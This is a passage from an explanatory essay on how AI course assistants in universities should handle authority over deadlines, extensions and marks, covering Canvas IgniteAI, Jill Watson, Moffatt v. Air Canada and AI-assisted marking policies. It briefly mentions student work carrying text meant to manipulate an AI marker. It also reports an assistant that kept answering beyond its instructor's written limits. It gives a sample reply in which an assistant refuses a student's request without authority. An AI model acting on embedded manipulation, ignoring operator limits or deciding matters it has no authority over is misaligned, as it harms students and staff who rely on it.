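# How AI course assistants should handle authority over grades, deadlines and exceptions

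## What course assistants do and who holds authority in a course

An AI course assistant is a program that answers questions from the students or staff of one course and, in some versions, acts in the software that runs the course. Universities mostly run their courses through a learning management system, a website that holds the readings, assignments, due dates and marks. Canvas, made by Instructure, leads that market. Early assistants, such as Georgia Tech's Jill Watson in 2016, only answered questions. Some newer ones can also move a due date, write to a student or propose a mark, so universities now have to decide which of these an assistant may do on its own.

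Authority is the recognised right to decide a matter, which differs from the technical ability to do so. A teaching assistant's login may allow changes to every mark in the course, but the assistant has no right to make most of them. People usually understand this about their own jobs, but somebody has to state it explicitly for software, because a program can do whatever its permissions allow.

### How an assistant gets from a message to an action

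When a student asks, "Can I hand in problem set 4 on Friday?", the software first searches the course documents for relevant passages, a step developers call retrieval. It gives those passages to a language model, along with standing instructions written beforehand by the university or the vendor. The text the model produces is often just the reply, but it may also be a structured request to another program, for instance to change this student's due date to Friday. The model doesn't change the date itself. Ordinary software receives the request, checks whether the account behind it has the necessary permission, and either makes the change or returns an error.

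Retrieval can fail without anyone noticing. Canvas has an AI search that covers content pages, announcements, discussion prompts and assignment descriptions, but *IgniteAI features in Canvas*, an Ohio University help page for staff, warns that the search cannot read PDFs or Word documents. Many syllabuses are PDFs, so an assistant that relied on such a search could find an assignment's due date but miss the late-work rule.

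There are three ways to limit what a course assistant can do, and they are not equally firm. An instructor can write "do not grant extensions" into the standing instructions, which the model will usually follow. A developer can leave the action out of the assistant's tools, so the model has no way to call it. Or the platform can deny permission to the assistant's account, so the request fails whatever the model produces. A university that says its assistant "cannot" change marks could mean any of these.

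### Five things an assistant can do with a request

When a student asks for two more days, a course assistant can respond in five ways. It can inform the student of the late-work rule and how to apply, without changing anything. It can recommend a decision to a member of staff ("this falls within the rule, grant it"), who then decides and carries out the decision. It can act on approval, preparing the whole change, including the new date and the message to the student, for the software to execute once a person clicks. It can decide alone and move the date, in which case staff find out later, and only if they look. Or it can escalate the case to a person who has the authority to decide it.

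An assistant that refuses the two-day extension may escalate the case or leave it there, and those outcomes are very different for the student.

The five are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Informing can cause a request to fail. If the assistant wrongly tells a student that the rule excludes her, and she asks nobody else, no one with authority ever sees her request. A log of the assistant's actions would be blank, because nothing changed in the course software. Similarly, acting on approval amounts to a human decision only if the human reads the draft before clicking.

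### What universities run today

IgniteAI Agent is the clearest working example of an assistant that acts on approval. Instructure opened it to Canvas administrators in January 2026 and to instructors in the following months. Students cannot use it. The Agent operates Canvas through more than 500 of the commands that Canvas offers to other programs. In *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas*, Instructure presents this as the point of the product, saying that other AI tools suggest and draft but leave the user to do the clicking. The abilities Instructure lists include creating assignments with due dates, managing extensions and overrides (due dates that apply only to chosen students), sending messages, and tracking submissions and grades.

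Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes* (2026) describe the approval step. After the instructor types a request, the Agent displays a draft of the action and the place in Canvas where it will happen, with buttons to approve or reject it. If the action would overwrite existing content, a warning also appears. After approval, the instructor gets a summary of what the Agent did.

In Instructure's *Canvas Next/IgniteAI Agent Demo Video*, an employee who also teaches calculus asked for a module covering eleven sections of a chapter, and the Agent stopped for approval at every step. He called this "a lot of babysitting" and said that colleagues were working on a way to approve a whole plan at once. That would save time, but an instructor who approves forty date changes at once has probably not considered each of the forty students. In the same demonstration, the Agent found the students who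 had scored under 70% on an assignment, built a remedial version for them alone, and drafted a message to them that would go out under the instructor's name. The Agent does not add a label to what it writes, so students may not know that software was involved.

The Agent will not modify grades in the gradebook. Instructure says it set this limit intentionally because grading needs the "utmost sensitivity". AI-suggested marks come from a separate feature, Grading Assistance, which a university can have without the Agent, according to Instructure's *What We Shared at the April 2026 New & Next Showcase* (2026). The company was also cautious with one AI-graded assignment type, which it first planned for high-stakes use but then rebuilt as a low-stakes check-in that adds no gradebook column.

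Several of the Agent's other limits have changed since the spring. *InstructureCon Conference Notes 2026* (2026), the On EdTech newsletter's account of Instructure's July conference, describes file uploads, which the Agent could not previously handle, and a form that helps instructors write requests for common tasks. It describes no change to the gradebook limit. It does report that a university's own agents can now act on Canvas through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. The gradebook limit applies to Instructure's Agent. An agent built by a university would instead have whatever limits the university and its Canvas permissions impose, and those could be looser.

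None of this depends much on how capable the underlying model is. In March Instructure said it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, and the later demonstration showed Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are Anthropic models, far less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026. Even if Instructure switched to a much better model, the rule about grades would still be a decision about authority.

Use of AI course assistants is patchier than the publicity suggests. The Agent comes with Canvas Next, the highest of three paid tiers. After free access for American institutions ended on 31 July 2026, the technology division at Stevens Institute of Technology adopted the lowest tier, which does not include the Agent (Stevens Institute of Technology, *Canvas IgniteAI*). *Higher Ed’s AI Integration Overhyped, New Data Shows* (Palmer, 2026) reported that no AI tool ranked among the top 100 external products that universities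 had connected to Canvas. That ranking leaves out Canvas's own features, so it does not measure use of the Agent. Attitudes may matter as much as price. In an Instructure survey of 1,125 people, between 88% and 94% were sceptical of AI for high-stakes grading or academic decisions (ListEdTech, *InstructureCon 2026*, 2026).

Instructure is testing Athena, a study coach for students that draws on their course materials, assignments and deadlines. On EdTech reported that fewer than fifty institutions are testing it this autumn, and that administrators seem to have no direct control over students' use of it.

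Instructors design many course assistants. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, optimisation and data analysis. Each instructor designed a tool with technical help from the researchers, who randomly assigned classes to introduce it immediately or a term later. Course-navigation tools, which deliver materials and help with logistics, appeared in 25 classes, coaching agents that question the student in 19, tutors for practice and exam preparation in 18, and simulations and role-play in 8 each. Student scores on supervised exams rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), though the trial was too small to tell which kinds of tool were responsible.

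The instructors' comments are more useful here than the exam scores. One noticed fewer emails about logistics and fewer visits to office hours, which is what a navigation tool should produce. Another rewrote the instructions several times to limit what the assistant would answer, but it "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions", which is a common way for written limits to fail. A third never released the planned agents because their answers were not accurate enough and there was no time left to improve them.

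### Who decides what in a university

Titles and procedures vary by country and institution, but the division of labour is fairly consistent. The instructor sets the rules of the course within the department's regulations and is responsible for the marks. In the United States, the instructor usually also decides on extensions. At many British universities, a central office or panel decides on longer extensions, partly so that students on different courses are treated the same.

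Instructors delegate some authority to teaching assistants and can overrule them. Teaching assistants mark to a scheme, answer questions and sometimes grant short extensions. People who compare an AI system to a member of staff most often have this role in mind (the Instructure employee called the Agent "a very enthusiastic TA"). The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because a human teaching assistant who is unsure about a case can go and ask the instructor.

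The disability office decides whether a student is entitled to an adjustment, such as extra time or flexible deadlines. It typically sends the instructor a letter that states the adjustment but not the diagnosis. The instructor must then apply the adjustment, and may discuss with the office how it fits the course, but may not demand the medical evidence or cancel the arrangement alone. An assistant is wrong to treat such a student's request as an ordinary request for more time, because the office has already decided that the student is entitled to the adjustment.

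An integrity panel or officer decides whether a student accused of cheating broke the rules and what the penalty is. Some universities let instructors settle minor first cases, usually on condition that they report them. An appeals body sits above all of these and considers whether the university followed its own procedure and whether there was bias or new evidence. It seldom marks the work again, because marking is a matter of academic judgement, meaning a judgement that requires an academic expert's opinion.

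During term, an instructor can correct a mark on a problem set in a minute. Once the final results have gone to the registrar or an examination board, the same correction may need a form and a second signature.

### Whose instructions the model follows

Universities usually use language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rather than building their own. These companies publish rules on whose instructions a model should prioritise when instructions conflict. The rules distinguish the organisation that builds a service on the model, which OpenAI calls the developer and Anthropic the operator, from the user who types into it. For an assistant that talks to students, the university or its vendor is the developer and the student is the user. For IgniteAI Agent, the user is the instructor, and students have no place in the order of priority even though the agent can change their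 deadlines.

In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec put OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that every policy and instruction carries an authority level and that the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of the higher one. A small set of hard rules binds everybody, but most of the rest are defaults that a developer or user may change. In August, OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), which clearly applies to an assistant with no power to grant extensions. A revision on 29 October reorganised the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent, according to the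 company's note as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly ranks Anthropic first, then operators, then users. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a reasonably trusted employer, following sensible instructions even when the employer gives no reason. Operators may restrict how Claude helps users, but they may not direct Claude to work against them. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look for help elsewhere. A university could therefore forbid its assistant to discuss extensions, but the assistant should still tell a student who asks for one that she needs to ask somebody else.

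So under either document, the university's instructions take priority over a student's message to "ignore the late-work rule." But a student who writes "Professor Lee already agreed to Friday" is making a factual claim rather than giving an instruction, and no ranking of instructions can establish whether that claim is true.

A larger gap is that the ranking treats the developer as a single authority, but a university has several. For example, an instructor might write "no extra time for anyone" into the assistant's instructions, and a student might reply that the disability office has approved flexible deadlines for her. The instructor's rule prevails if the assistant goes by rank alone, even though the office's decision binds the instructor on this point within the university. The model companies' rules do not contain the university's division of authority, so somebody has to write it into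 the assistant.

### Six requests

This example uses an invented first-year statistics course with 400 students, one instructor and eight teaching assistants. Under its published rule, any student who asks before the deadline gets an extension of up to two days on any problem set. Longer extensions require supporting documents. During one week the course assistant receives these six messages.

1. A student asks when the problem set is due. The date is in the course documents, unless a later announcement changed it.

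2. A student asks, the evening before the deadline, for two more days. The published rule already grants this, and checking it takes little more than a clock.

3. A student whose grandmother has died asks for ten days and has no documents. To agree would be to make an exception, a decision to depart from a stated course rule in a particular case.

4. A student points out that her four answers earned 7, 8, 6 and 9 marks and that the recorded total is 28. It should be 30. The sum is beyond dispute, but this is a summative mark, one that counts towards the course result.

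5. A student believes that his essay, which received 62, deserves 68, and explains why. No addition will settle this one, since it turns on academic judgement.

6. A student who is asking about something else admits that she used AI on the last essay, which the course rules forbid. She has made no request about it, and the assistant now holds the makings of an integrity case that no member of staff has heard of.

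How hard a request is to get right is only loosely related to how much authority it needs. If the instructor clicked to approve it, IgniteAI Agent could give the bereaved student her ten-day extension, a decision thoughtful people might disagree about. But it could not change a score from 28 to 30, even though that request is easier to get right.

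## The view that the assistant should inform and refer, and decide nothing

On this view, the assistant may tell a student when the problem set is due, explain the late-work rule and help her write a request. It may not grant or refuse requests, or change anything in the course software. Of the six requests in the statistics course, it could complete only the question about the due date, and a person would make any decisions the others required.

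Some universities already run assistants this way. Arizona State University's Syllabot uses documents the instructor uploads to answer questions about due dates and late work. *A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant* (2025) describes a programming course in South Korea where students asked the assistant general questions but took critical or grade-related ones to live sessions or the course's question board. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype built at MacEwan University in Canada, in which a chatbot explains the rules on deferring an exam and faculty approve or deny each request.

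### Why a person should settle anything on the record

The main argument for this view is that a person should have to answer for the decision. A student who loses ten marks for lateness can ask the instructor why, and the instructor has to give a reason, which a head of department can then reject. If software made the decision, the student will probably get a fluent explanation on request, but nobody has taken responsibility for the decision. The student still has to find a person, who then has to defend or undo a decision they didn't make.

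People who hold this view think a student is owed a decision from someone who stands to lose something if the decision is wrong. They can grant that a good model would decide most extension requests as sensibly as a tired instructor would. Better models therefore don't weaken the argument much, although they do increase what is lost by not letting a model decide.

Students can also remember a fixed boundary, such as "The assistant can't change your marks or deadlines", more easily than a conditional rule, such as "The assistant can grant up to two days unless the assignment is a group project or you have already had two extensions". The fixed boundary might also match what some users expect. In a seven-person test of AI assistants at the University of Edinburgh, one participant already thought of a chatbot as a "help" tool and not a "do" tool.

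The boundary is also easy to enforce, because the university can deny the assistant's account permission to change anything. If a student talks the assistant into agreeing to an extension, the deadline stays the same. IgniteAI Agent, by contrast, has permission to change due dates and relies on an instructor to catch mistakes before clicking.

The weak point of this view is its assumption that informing students is safe. Students act on what the assistant tells them, and the results go on their academic record. How much this matters depends on how often the answers are wrong.

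### Jill Watson's accuracy

The best-known assistant of this kind is Jill Watson, which Ashok Goel's group at Georgia Tech has rebuilt several times since 2016. The first version worked in an online course on artificial intelligence with about 300 students, who posted roughly 10,000 messages a term. According to Georgia Tech's *Artificial Intelligence Course Creates AI Teaching Assistant*, the developers fed it about 40,000 past postings and had it answer only routine questions. For the first weeks, it posted odd and irrelevant answers in a forum that students couldn't see. Human teaching assistants then passed on its better answers to students, and by the end of March it was posting directly whenever its confidence in an answer reached 97%. On 26 April, Goel told the students that Jill was a program.

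That 97% was the program's own score, not a measured accuracy. *AI-Powered Learning* (2020) gives measured figures for the next versions. In 2017 Jill answered about 21% of questions and was right about 80% of the time. By 2020 it answered about 96% and was right about 86% of the time. An assistant that only informs can still do more damage as it becomes more useful. Although Jill's accuracy improved, its wrong answers rose from about 4% of all questions to about 13% because it answered many more questions.

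*Jill Watson* (Taneja, Maiti and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 version of the assistant, which uses ChatGPT and answers only from material the instructor has approved. If a student asks "When is it due?", the software first uses the earlier conversation to work out that "it" means Assignment 2. It then retrieves up to twenty passages, five at a time, and instructs ChatGPT to use only those, to cite the document and page, and to say it doesn't know if the answer isn't there. Finally, ChatGPT checks whether the passages imply the answer. If they don't, the student sees a warning that confidence is low and that she should check for herself. In one example, the assistant gave the date and hour for Mini-Project 2 and cited page 13 of the syllabus. The first version that students used had neither citations nor warnings.

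Goel's *The Return of Jill Watson* reports tests on several sets of made-up questions before the system went into classes. Jill typically got more than 90% right when the answer came from a textbook, but only about 75–80% when it came from a syllabus. This difference is a problem for the inform-and-refer view. A student who gets a muddled account of semantic networks can read the chapter, but the syllabus is where the deadlines and late penalties are.

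Goel doesn't explain the gap. One likely cause is that syllabuses scatter related facts. Taneja and colleagues mention that an exam and its date can appear on different lines, and they had ChatGPT summarize each passage partly to reconnect such facts.

In the test by Taneja and colleagues, 35 of 150 answers failed, and human annotators judged about two of those (5.7%) potentially harmful. Most of the rest were classed as confusing, a category that included plainly wrong answers as well as ones full of irrelevant material. Students may notice an irrelevant answer and ask again, but they are much less likely to notice that a clear, polite answer gives the wrong date.

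These figures are old and come from an old model, GPT-3.5. Georgia Tech repeated the 75% to 97% range when it described the system again in September 2025. According to the project's web page, *Jill Watson*, a newer system called MuDoC ran under the Jill Watson name in a course that autumn, but there seems to be no published breakdown by source for it.

The closest recent evidence comes from the MacEwan prototype. Three human raters scored its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 on whether the documents supported them and, separately, on whether they were correct. The averages were 1.63 for support and 1.24 for correctness. Answers about exam deferrals averaged a perfect 2 for support but only 1.37 for correctness. An answer can therefore come entirely from the right document and still be wrong or incomplete, so a citation protects against errors less than it seems to.

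The prototype ran on a very small model. When Farinas and colleagues gave the same passages to larger models, GPT-5.4 scored 1.84 for correctness. That score came from an AI judge, which had rated the prototype more generously than the human raters did. Models have improved again since then, so reading errors should continue to decline. Better reading won't help when the syllabus gives Tuesday and a later announcement gives Thursday, or when the right answer depends on which student is asking.

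### Harm from a wrong deadline

In a case from England and Wales, a tutor's statement about a deadline was wrong for one student. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews complaints that students there could not settle with their universities. Its *Disabled students* (2026) describes a student whose support plan gave extra time on all coursework. Eight days before the extended deadline, the module tutor told the whole class that submission had closed. The student submitted on time anyway, but nobody marked the work and the university recorded a fail. The work didn't count towards the module grade, but students could use its data in the coursework that did. The OIA found the complaint partly justified.

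An assistant reading from the syllabus could make the same mistake every time such a student asked. The mistake would be hard to catch, since the answer would be right for almost everyone else. If this student had believed the tutor, there would have been no submitted work to argue over.

A wrong statement can even be worse for the student than a wrong decision. Suppose a problem set is due on Wednesday. If an assistant with permission to change dates mistakenly moves one student's deadline to Friday, Canvas records her Friday submission as on time. If an assistant without that permission mistakenly tells her the deadline is Friday, her Friday submission is two days late and she loses marks, even though changing the deadline was the bigger breach of authority.

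The penalty can be large even when the delay is tiny. OIA's *Academic appeal* (2024) describes a student who submitted an assignment four minutes late and whose university cut the mark from 58% to the pass mark. The work was due on the first anniversary of a close relative's death. The student and the university later settled.

A partial remedy is for the assistant to read due dates from the student's own Canvas record, which shows individual extensions, rather than the syllabus. This works only if staff have entered the extension.

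### When a statement becomes a commitment

When people ask whether a university must honour a wrong answer that a student relied on, they usually cite an airline case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, applied within the week and got no refund.

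The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The correct page on the site did not excuse Air Canada, because customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

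The chatbot in this case misdescribed a rule, and that was enough to make its operator responsible, even though the chatbot promised nothing, had no power to grant a discount and didn't claim to have granted one. A university that takes away its assistant's power to decide is therefore still responsible for what the assistant tells students about the rules.

Legally, the ruling does not carry over very far to universities. Lerners LLP's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* notes that the tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, and Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court. The post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) on Barry Sookman's blog reads the decision as an incremental step about chatbots on public commercial websites. The duty of care came from the relationship between a company and its customer, which is only part of the relationship between a university and a student.

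There seems to be no ruling yet on a university's chatbot, but Canadian courts have held universities and colleges to statements written by people. Alexi's *What are the elements of a negligent misrepresentation?* quotes a 2007 Ontario decision against Laurentian University that applied the same five-part test. York University's *Ontario Students Succeed in Suing their College for Negligent Misrepresentation* describes students who won over misleading course descriptions. It would be odd to hold a university responsible for its printed brochure but not for its course assistant.

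The remedy a student wants is a bigger legal obstacle than the chatbot's involvement. Moffatt wanted money, while a student who missed a deadline usually wants a penalty removed. Mondaq's *Claims Against Educational Institutions* explains that a Canadian student who wants to reverse an academic decision must first use the university's own procedures, and can then go to court only for judicial review, in which a judge examines how the university reached its decision. An appeals panel or an ombudsman is therefore likely to see such a case long before a judge does.

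These bodies do look at what the university told the student. The OIA's *Academic appeals* (2026) describes a law student who lost marks for late work on a preliminary module after the offer letter and other messages had indicated that the course started later. The OIA found the complaint justified.

Some universities try to settle the matter in advance with a disclaimer. Ulster University tells students that no "contract, agreement, decision, or commitment of any kind" may be based on its chatbot's replies, that they must verify everything, and that the university accepts no liability for errors. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt* thought customers shouldn't have to do similar double-checking. The case doesn't settle whether such terms would be enforceable, because Air Canada referred to its contract terms but never produced them, and a Canadian small-claims decision isn't binding in Northern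 Ireland.

A blanket disclaimer, whatever its legal force, is hard to reconcile with the inform-and-refer view, because the university can't tell students to ask the assistant first and then blame them for believing it. A fairer rule would be to put a student who reasonably relied on a wrong answer in the position she would have been in without it, which is also how the tribunal measured Moffatt's loss. For a deadline, the university only has to accept the work as on time. The instructor can still correct the assistant and hold everyone to the real date from then on. The university would have to keep the conversation so that students don't have to rely on their own screenshots, as Moffatt did.

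### What a refusal and hand-over should contain

An assistant that decides nothing will turn down requests constantly, so how it refuses matters a great deal. Taneja and colleagues give a typical example from a real class. A student asked for a homework's grading rubric, and Jill Watson replied that its documents didn't contain it and recommended checking Canvas or contacting the instructor. That reply is honest and adequate for a rubric request, but it wouldn't help enough if a student needed a decision, because it doesn't pass the request on and the student has to start again.

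In a better refusal, the assistant first makes clear that it can't decide, so that the student doesn't mistake its answer for a no. It then names the person or office that can decide and tells her when to expect an answer. The timing matters even when the request is granted. The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman's *Decision Report 201806418* (2020) concerns a complaint from a bereaved student at the University of Glasgow, who learned only on the day her dissertation was due that she would get an extension. The ombudsman found the delay unreasonable.

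She also needs to know whether the deadline still applies while she waits. Students will guess if nobody tells them, and a student who guesses wrong will either hand in the work late or needlessly spend the week of a funeral on a problem set.

The assistant should then show her the summary it plans to send and let her correct it or remove details. A member of staff may read nothing else before deciding, so an error in the summary can easily lead to a wrong decision. If the rule requires evidence, the hand-over should explain what kind. The OIA upheld one complaint partly because a university hadn't clearly explained what evidence it needed for a late request (*Pregnancy, parenthood and childcare*).

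The assistant shouldn't predict whether a request will be granted, even to be kind. "I'm sure they'll say yes" could lead a student to rely on a wrong answer, as the customer did in *Moffatt*, and "this probably won't succeed" may stop a student from asking.

Finally, the assistant must offer a direct route to a person when someone may be at risk. Jill Watson has a filter that detects messages about self-harm, but Taneja and colleagues describe no hand-over to a human. Such a filter keeps unsafe text out of the conversation but does nothing for a student who mentions, halfway through a request about a deadline, that she doesn't want to be here any more. She needs a phone number that somebody answers, and the university needs to decide beforehand who will answer it.

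For the student whose grandmother has died, and who wants ten days and has no documents, a bad reply might read:

> I'm so sorry for your loss. Extensions of more than two days require supporting documents, so unfortunately you don't qualify. But instructors are usually very understanding about bereavement, so please take all the time you need! You can contact your instructor with any other questions.

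Each part of this sounds reasonable. But "you don't qualify" is a decision, and one the assistant has no authority to make, since the instructor could grant an exception. "Take all the time you need" then sounds like permission. The student doesn't learn who decides, when she'll hear or what happens on Thursday, and no member of staff knows that she asked. A good reply is longer and a bit less smooth:

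> I'm sorry about your grandmother. I can't grant or refuse extra time. Dr Shah, who runs the course, decides on extensions longer than two days and replies by 5 p.m. on the next working day. Your deadline is still Thursday at 5 p.m. until she confirms a change. The course rule gives two extra days to any student who asks before the deadline, so I have included that in your request. If you agree, I will send her this: "My grandmother has died and I am asking for ten extra days on problem set 4. I don't have any documents. If you need time to decide, please confirm the two days now." You can change or remove anything in it first. The rule asks for supporting documents for longer extensions, and Dr Shah can tell you what she would accept or whether she can make an exception. If you would rather talk to someone, you can call student support on the number below. If you or anyone else may be in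 danger, please call the emergency number now.

This reply still leaves the university to decide when a request counts as made. If the student presses "send" on Wednesday night and Dr Shah reads the message on Friday, the student surely asked before the deadline, but the course rules should say so.

### How often students ask for a person

A hand-over only helps if students use it. Phung, Brooks and colleagues studied whether they do in *Closing the Loop* (2026, first released in October 2025), which covers a four-week online Python programming course at the University of Michigan. Students could request AI hints on their code and received them in about 20 seconds. A student who rated a hint unhelpful could anonymously send the problem to an instructor with a note on what was still unclear. The tool warned that the instructor's answer might take up to 24 hours.

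Of the 82 students, 71 requested 673 hints. They rated 146 of these unhelpful but escalated only 16, which is 11% of the unhelpful hints and about 2% of all hints. Nine students made those escalations.

The study shows that an escalation button need not overwhelm staff. The instructor took 17.8 minutes on average to reply after opening a request, so all sixteen requests took under five hours. But the study doesn't establish that students rarely need a person.

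The other 130 unhelpful hints may still have left some students stuck. Some may have solved the problem themselves or asked for another hint, but others may have decided that an answer the next day would be no use, or given up. The wait averaged 13.5 hours, which Phung and colleagues think probably kept the number of escalations down. The stakes were also low, as students could resubmit their work and most got full marks. A student facing a late penalty might press the button much more readily, or might be more afraid to press it, and it would be hard to offer her anonymity.

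A more serious problem with applying the result to deadlines and rules is that students could escalate only after rating a hint unhelpful, so they had to notice that something was wrong. This is easier with code, because a bad hint usually leaves students with a program that still doesn't work. Among the nine students who escalated at all, incorrect hints were the most likely to go to the instructor, at 54%. A wrong deadline gives no such signal until it has passed. A low escalation rate could therefore mean that a course assistant's answers are good, or that students believe the bad ones.

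Staff can also look for students who need help. *Surfacing Isolated Learners with Outcome-Independent Mediation of Feedback between Teachers and Students* (Park, Medhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard on which Georgia Tech instructors review questions that Jill Watson left unresolved. One student in the data reported understanding the material throughout, and only the unresolved requests for help suggested otherwise. Reviewing these questions catches students who stop asking, but it misses those who accepted a confident wrong answer.

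The Michigan results also cast doubt on the assumption that a person will do better. One of the researchers, an experienced Python teacher, judged only seven of the sixteen instructor replies to be of high quality. Where the AI hint had been incorrect, six of the seven human replies also fell short. These are small numbers from a single judge, and debugging is a different skill from deciding on an extension. But the hard cases are the ones that reach the instructor, and referring them to a person doesn't by itself ensure a good answer.

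### Staff time and delay

The obvious objection to this view is that staff would spend time on decisions that need no thought. Suppose the statistics course sets eight problem sets and one student in ten asks for two more days on each. Staff would get 320 requests a term and, at three minutes each, spend sixteen hours approving extensions that the published rule already allows.

Delay is probably the worse problem. Nearly all of the 13.5-hour wait in Michigan passed before the instructor opened the request. With a similar wait, a student who asks the evening before a deadline would get her answer the next morning at best, after she has decided whether to stay up all night. Delay is also harder on students with a job or a sick child, who can't rearrange their week at short notice.

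People who hold this view can reasonably reply that much of the time spent on a request goes into finding out what the student wants and which rule applies, and the assistant can do that before anyone opens the message. The Michigan instructor called the information in the initial request "really helpful". With clear summaries, a teaching assistant could get through a dozen requests for two-day extensions in a few minutes. The bereavement request would take longer, as supporters of this view would say it should.

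They can also argue that 320 requests for the same two-day extension suggest a bad rule. If everyone who asks gets the extension, the course could set the later date for everyone, or publish a two-day grace period that nobody has to request. Then no one has to decide individual requests, and the assistant only has to explain the rule correctly.

The problem of delay is harder to solve. A course could promise to pause a deadline while a student waits for an answer to her request for more time, which would protect her from a slow reply. But that pause is an extension that nobody approved. If the software applies it, the software is granting short extensions under a fixed rule, and the people who wanted it to decide nothing have accepted one of the decisions they meant to rule out.

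## The view that the assistant should draft marks and a person should decide

Marking takes up far more of a teacher's time than deadline requests do. On this view, the assistant reads each piece of work, compares it with the marking criteria, and proposes a mark with comments. A member of staff accepts, changes or rejects the proposal, and the student sees nothing until that person approves it.

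Marking a single assignment can take more work than it seems. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) imagines an instructor who sets a 1,500-word essay for fifty students and writes 200 words of feedback on each. The instructor reads and writes 85,000 words in total, almost the length of Orwell's *1984*. In the invented statistics course, eight teaching assistants sharing 400 scripts equally would also have fifty each.

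Those eight people also won't mark alike. Some will be stricter than others, and some will get less patient as they work through the scripts. Instructure argues that AI suggestions drawn from the same criteria give all of them a "reliable baseline", and there is some evidence for this. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a research project led at Cambridge, describes a test in which three models re-marked 100 essays over five days. Two of them gave the identical mark at least 98% of the time, and the third did so 84% of the time. A human marker is unlikely to be that consistent.

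Supporters can add that a person is still responsible for the mark, as in the inform-and-refer view. Students may also get fuller comments, since AI feedback in the OpRaise tests was three to eight times as long as the human feedback.

All of this depends on the marker noticing when a draft is wrong.

### Drafting marks in Canvas

Canvas's Grading Assistance drafts marks and leaves the decision to the instructor. Instructure made it generally available on 18 April 2026, switched off by default. Instructure's *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader?* describes the steps. The instructor opens an essay in SpeedGrader, Canvas's marking screen, and clicks Auto-Evaluate. The software compares the essay with the instructor's rubric, a table describing each level of performance on each criterion, and fills in a rating and a comment for every criterion. The instructor changes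 anything she disagrees with and clicks Submit Assessment. Students then see a label saying that the evaluation was AI-assisted, though messages from IgniteAI Agent carry no such label.

Instructure tells instructors that they "must review and approve" every score and comment. But an instructor with fifty essays and a deadline could click Auto-Evaluate and then Submit Assessment without reading the essay.

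A teacher who approved the draft mark without reading the essay could miss serious problems. Instructure says its marking tool doesn't check whether factual claims are true, whether the cited sources are credible, or whether the essay meets the word limit, so an essay with invented references could get a respectable draft mark. Submitted work can also contain text meant to manipulate the AI marker, and Instructure acknowledges that the tool has limited defences against this.

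### What universities allow

The University of Melbourne's rule is close to the Canvas design. The university's *Using AI for student assessment and feedback* lets staff use AI to support their evaluation of students' work, for example to assess written answers against a rubric. Staff must review the output and remain responsible for the judgement. They may not rely on generative AI alone to allocate marks. Before using a new tool of this kind, they need an associate dean's endorsement and must tell students what the tool is for and how to opt out. A student who opts out gets a mark and feedback from staff alone.

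*LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback* (Gordon and Walker, 2025) sets out principles drawn up jointly by the London School of Economics (LSE), King's College London and the University of Southampton. The principles sound similar to this view but put the steps in a different order, because the educator should do the primary reading and assessment except in specific circumstances. They allow AI-assisted marking but prohibit AI-generated marking, in which a system produces marks with little or no human involvement. Multiple-choice tests and similar formats are exempt. The guidance is for a pilot at LSE in 2025/26, which excluded dissertations.

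In one of the worked examples, a lecturer with more than 100 essays to mark in two weeks reads each one, then writes an anonymous summary of which criteria the student met and how fully. Microsoft's Copilot turns the summary and the rubric into feedback, which the lecturer edits. Copilot never sees the essay, and it drafts an explanation of a judgement the lecturer has already made. Under these principles, the assistant may draft the comments but not the mark, so they support only half of the view that the assistant should draft and a person should decide.

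The University of Sydney's undated *Should we use generative artificial intelligence tools for marking and feedback?* goes further, saying staff must not use AI to derive or determine marks "at any stage" of summative assessment. A human marker must also write the first version of the comments, although an approved AI tool may then improve the wording or suggest additions. For work that doesn't count towards the final grade, AI may generate both marks and feedback, provided students know and staff regularly review the results.

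A summary can easily obscure how strict Sydney's guidelines are. Universitas 21 (2025), a network of research universities, described Sydney's position as one in which AI can't determine final grades "without human oversight". Canvas's Grading Assistance would satisfy that description, but Sydney's guidelines would forbid it. University of Sydney's *Education in the age of AI* (2026), a green paper from August, calls for "explicit human accountability for AI-informed decisions", which is compatible with both Canvas's tool and Sydney's guidelines. Phrases such as "human oversight" and "human accountability" don't settle the important question of whether the human sees the essay or the AI's mark first.

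### How close AI marks come to human marks

OpRaise tested AI marking much more carefully than a busy instructor would. It used 761 psychology essays that 125 students at three British universities had volunteered, all of which examiners had already marked in the normal way. The researchers used a fifth of the essays to choose the best instructions from 27 possible versions for each of three models, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some versions included the full rubric, the usual spread of marks and a warning against bunching marks in the middle. The researchers then combined the three models' marks in a weighted average.

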